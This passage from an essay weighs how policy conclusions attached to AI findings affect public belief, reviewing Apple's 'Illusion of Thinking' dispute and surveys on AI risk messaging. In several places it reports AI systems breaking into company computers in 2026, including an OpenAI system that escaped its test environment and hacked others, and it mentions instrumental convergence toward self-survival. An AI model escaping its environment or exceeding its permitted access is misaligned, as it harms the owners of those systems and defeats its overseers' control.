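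Many philosophers and scientists would reject at least one of these assumptions. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning and speech, from *phenomenal consciousness*, in which there is something it feels like to be in that state. A workspace might give a system the first without the second. Supporters of integrated information theory, a rival account, hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, so no program could make an ordinary digital computer conscious.

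People who are sure that machines can't feel anything therefore have no need to dispute Gurnee's measurements. They might do so anyway if they take the result to mean "AI is conscious", and the name makes that reading easy. A term borrowed from a theory of consciousness puts part of that conclusion into the description of the finding. A duller phrase, such as "shared information channel", would lose the connection to neuroscience but would not encourage readers to conclude that AI is conscious.

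### Apple's puzzles

People also attach sceptical conclusions to findings about AI. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. They gave the models four kinds of puzzle and made each gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

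On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, has a title that implies a conclusion, that reasoning models only seem to think. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, asked whether the paper was a knockout blow for them. Other readers concluded that human-level AI was far away and that warnings about its dangers were therefore hype. Some defenders of the models questioned Apple's motive instead, since the company was behind its competitors in AI and published the paper just before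 its annual developer conference.

Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disputed the evidence in a short reply that named an AI model as co-author. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi answers wouldn't fit within the models' output limit, since the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. When he asked the models for a program that would print the moves, they could write one.

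Lawsen later said the reply was partly a joke and contained mistakes. He was right about the impossible puzzles, but they didn't explain all of the failures. The models also failed at river crossings that have short solutions, and at towers whose solutions would have fitted within the limit.

Even the valid failures don't establish that the models can't reason. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve an eight-disc tower, which takes 255 moves, about 77% of the time. With ten discs its success rate falls to 36%, and with twelve to less than 2%. This looks like a sudden collapse even though the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed. A person writing out the 4,095 moves for twelve discs by hand would probably make a mistake too. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, so that finding by Apple's researchers still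 needed explaining.

The inference from failure on puzzles to safety is even weaker. It assumes that a system must solve long puzzles unaided before it can do harm, but an AI helping a hacker can write a program to do the tedious part. The models Apple tested also date from early 2025 or before, so their failures are little evidence about systems released a year later.

Apple's critics could run the puzzles themselves, and within days they were arguing about the boat sizes in the puzzles and the limits on the models' output. Anthropic's critics had much less to discuss apart from the company's reasons for publishing, because they had no attack logs to examine.

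## What has been measured about public acceptance of AI risk claims?

No published experiment seems to have tested how attaching different conclusions to the same AI risk finding affects whether people believe it. The closest studies change the wording or subject of a message, and most measure concern, liking or willingness to act.

The closest study tested whether describing AI in human terms affects public perceptions of it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American adults seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The articles came in two versions that differed only in wording. For example, one said that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading,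 participants answered questions about AI, including whether humans might lose control of it and whether safety testing works.

The human wording made little or no difference to readers' views. A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views shifted substantially, so a single reading session can change people's minds. But the other four groups had fewer than 200 people each, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could build up over years of reading such language. Their result is mildly reassuring about names like "global workspace", though the main survey questions concerned AI's effects and risks.

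The fifth group's articles warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons and called for immediate action. We therefore can't tell whether readers responded to the warning, the call or both.

Researchers could adapt this method to run the missing test. They might take a published account of an AI system breaking into a company's computers and give it one of four endings: no comment, advice on security, a call for licences, or a call for a pause. They would then ask readers how likely it is that the break-in happened as described. With about 540 readers per ending, they could probably detect an effect as small as Kahan's.

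### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the 2023 statement on extinction said it drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and the second was split equally between Americans and Britons. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw no headlines.

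Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

The effects on concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, were less consistent. In the first study, the existential headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered ratings of how serious such harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The third, larger study found a 0.11-point increase, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so a few stray results were to be expected. Their conclusion that there is no consistent evidence that existential headlines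 distract people from immediate harms seems right.

But the experiments can't test the part of the critics' complaint about how newspapers and governments spend their time. A parliament may have time for only one bill, even if people worry about both extinction and biased hiring software. The experiments also used forecasts and general claims about AI's dangers, and didn't test whether people accept a particular technical result.

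### Labels people like and messages that move them

Scott Alexander suggested talking about the danger from AI without the philosophy, but William MacAskill doubted that the public would like that message better. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has since run three pilot studies relevant to their disagreement. In one, about 1,200 British adults read the names and descriptions of several causes and rated how much they liked each from 1 to 7. AI safety averaged 6.00 and longtermism 4.75. A randomly chosen rating of AI safety would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of longtermism about 78% of the time. In another pilot, with about 2,100 Americans, longtermism did worst whether people saw the name, a description or both.

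The results would have surprised some users of the prediction site Manifold, who gave a 72% chance that the British respondents would prefer "effective giving" (choosing charities by evidence) to AI safety.

These ratings support Alexander's advice if the aim is to be liked, but they don't show that longtermism makes people doubt findings about AI. Hardly anyone could be against "AI safety", and a person can like it while thinking that AI is already perfectly safe. Longtermism also scored above the middle of the scale, so the average respondent did not dislike it. And since respondents rated the items side by side, the differences may be larger than if people encountered only one of them.

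In the remaining pilot, about 1,400 Americans read one of two descriptions of each cause. For AI, the milder description covered research and regulation, and the more controversial one covered threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally liked the more controversial descriptions less, although the gap varied a lot by cause. Rethink Priorities cautions against relying heavily on any of these pilots until someone has repeated them with other wordings.

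Campaigners have also tested which messages would make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans groups of four messages from a set of 18, and asked which in each group was most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

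Participants could only rank the messages against one another, so one theme had to come last, and extinction's low ranking doesn't show that warnings about it put people off. A mother may find extinction quite plausible and still prefer to sign a petition about her son's chatbot, because she knows what she is asking for. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low ranking partly by people's defences against thoughts of death, but they didn't measure those defences, and Many Labs 4 has cast doubt on that kind of effect.

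People who reject a statement about AI risk may still accept the facts behind it. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the public agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, which 36% of that group mentioned, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Someone could give that reason whether they put the danger from AI at 1% or at zero.

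### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience believed before and after hearing a case for AI risk, although the claim was a forecast rather than a technical finding. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then took questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, and from the audience.

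Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the median rose from 50% to 70%, a move of one range on a scale of seven. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority started at 93%, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96%.

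People who had heard only a little about the arguments before changed their estimates the most. Of these 15 people, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The audience was far from typical. People who attend a weekday evening talk about the risk of human extinction are unusually interested in the subject, and their median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The matched sample also covers only about half of the roughly 180 people who attended, and it would miss anyone who left early because the talk irritated them.

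The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness to the speaker, or because an hour of thinking about any danger makes it seem more likely. Kestin and Soares mention the social pressure but still conclude that such an event can "meaningfully shift risk perceptions", which is more than the design can show. They could have created a control group by allocating seats by lottery and surveying the people who missed out. Asking everyone again a month later would have shown whether the change lasted. And since everybody heard the same talk, the study can't show how the audience would have responded if Soares had argued for a different policy, or for none.

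### Familiarity and concern

Sceptics of AI risk may not have heard the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, gives this idea some support. Experts who knew more about *instrumental convergence*, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

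The first of these relationships is weak, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through a fellowship for people working on the subject, who were presumably both familiar with it and concerned about it. In the Harvard audience, people who had read more about the arguments did not arrive with clearly higher or lower estimates.

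### Views of AI scientists, and the parties

Americans thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, according to national survey data from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*). The trustworthiness of AI scientists averaged 2.97 out of 5 in February 2025, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists in November 2023. AI scientists got their lowest score, 2.33, on avoiding unintended consequences.

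Liberals and conservatives disagreed much less about AI scientists than about climate scientists. Across all 13 questions, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. For AI scientists, the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology explained 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists but only 2% for AI scientists in 2025.

A poor opinion of AI scientists may not make people doubt findings about AI risk, and could make them more likely to believe those findings. A person who thinks that AI scientists are careless will readily believe that one of their systems broke into somebody's computers. Distrust of climate scientists has no such effect, because they don't cause the warming they report. The survey also covered AI scientists as a single group, but someone who distrusts the people who build chatbots may trust those who test them for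 danger.

Later surveys also found little political division. In October 2025, a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 Americans found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The university describes AI as "not a polarized issue", although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 Americans. Left–right ideology did not predict whether people wanted AI regulated, but people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation.

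It is unclear whether opinion has divided since then, because no 2026 survey with results by party has been found. The best clue is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which reports on focus groups in July and August. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. A case for safety guardrails worked with conservative and liberal men and women. It began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to the OpenAI system that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe.

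Focus groups are small and can't show what share of either party would agree. This message presented the break-in and the demand for guardrails together, so the responses can't show whether the demand made people more or less likely to believe the break-in happened. The last group met on 20 August, more than three weeks before President Trump dismissed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. If voters take their view of AI from party leaders, the earlier surveys may be out of date.

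### How far do the results from climate and evolution carry over?

Attaching a conclusion to a technical finding can change whether people believe the finding through logic, what the conclusion suggests about the speaker, motivated reasoning, or how welcome it makes the finding. All four could affect acceptance of AI risk claims, but probably not to the same degree as in older disputes.

Research on evolution is a poor guide to whether people will reject AI risk findings that seem to contradict their beliefs. Devout students accepted evolution much less if they thought it ruled out God, because they were very sure that God exists. Few people are that sure of anything an AI risk finding seems to contradict. The nearest equivalent may be the conviction that machines can't have minds, but Hou's participants hardly reacted to language that attributed minds to machines.

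Climate change is a closer comparison, since the conclusions are mostly about policy. But party loyalty divides Americans much less over AI. This should weaken motivated reasoning, because a Republican who says he fears AI is unlikely to lose friends over it. It should also weaken the appeal of a welcome conclusion, because fewer people have a side that wants the finding to be true. Listeners can also infer less about a speaker's other politics from a call for AI licences than from a call for a carbon tax.

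People can dislike a remedy for reasons unrelated to party. A programmer who uses AI all day might resent a pause however he votes, and that resentment could make him doubt the danger. Milder rules should provoke less resentment. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between hypothetical sets of rules, those that prioritized safety had a 12-point advantage over those that prioritized innovation, and ideology again made no difference. If scientists lose credibility mainly by recommending unpopular policies, as the experiments on Dr Wilson suggest, they should lose little by recommending some regulation of AI.

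An AI researcher who endorsed a candidate would have no such protection. Trump supporters lost trust in *Nature* because it backed Joe Biden, and they would probably lose trust in an AI journal that did the same.

A speaker's motives matter more to listeners when the speaker has a commercial interest. When an AI company reports a break-in by its own system, listeners may trust the report more because the company seems reluctant to make it, or less because the company seems to be promoting an agenda. If the company also proposes a policy that would benefit it, listeners have a strong reason to suspect an agenda. Many are suspicious from the start. In a survey of five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

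A company could therefore lose more credibility than a university scientist by attaching a self-serving policy to its findings, and it could gain credibility by recommending a policy that costs it money. The experiments on climate scientists don't measure the size of these effects, because Dr Wilson, the scientist in them, had no product to sell.

Expert disagreement strengthens all four routes, at least for forecasts. In the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, but the average was 16.2%, so a minority must have given far higher figures. Listeners who can't rely on a consensus have to decide whom to trust, so the speaker's motives matter more. They can also find a qualified expert who supports whatever they would like to believe, which gives their hopes and dislikes more influence.

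The logical route becomes stronger because people hold the belief less firmly. If someone is 98% sure of a finding, gives an unrelated conclusion a 10% chance, and then accepts on trust that the finding implies the conclusion, her belief in the finding should fall only to 83%. The listener in the earlier example started 60% sure and ended at 13%. Most Americans know, or have at least heard many times, that climate scientists agree about the cause of warming, but nobody can assure them that experts agree in the same way about extinction from AI.

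Once outsiders have examined the records of a break-in, experts disagree much less about whether it happened than about how likely AI is to kill everyone. A scientist who reports a break-in can protect the report's credibility by keeping it separate from that forecast. If she presents the break-in as proof that AI will probably kill everyone, people who trust the experts with low estimates have a reason to doubt her account of the break-in too.

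Fast-changing evidence should weaken motivated reasoning when the new evidence is clear, as when a video lowered even loyal voters' opinion of the British government. Few people have long defended a position on AI agents, so most can change their minds without embarrassment. But because their views are less settled, a loss of trust in the speaker could do more harm to their belief in a finding about a new AI system than it did to belief in climate change among Zhang's participants.

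The speed also makes scientists' claims go out of date quickly. Someone who announces that a result proves AI harmless, or that disaster is two years away, may be visibly wrong before most of the public has heard of the result, and listeners will remember that when she reports the next one. The speaker route therefore gets stronger over time, which one-off survey experiments would miss. Hoes and Gilardi questioned their participants two years before the break-ins of 2026, and headlines about AI escaping human control might have a different effect on people who have read about those break-ins.
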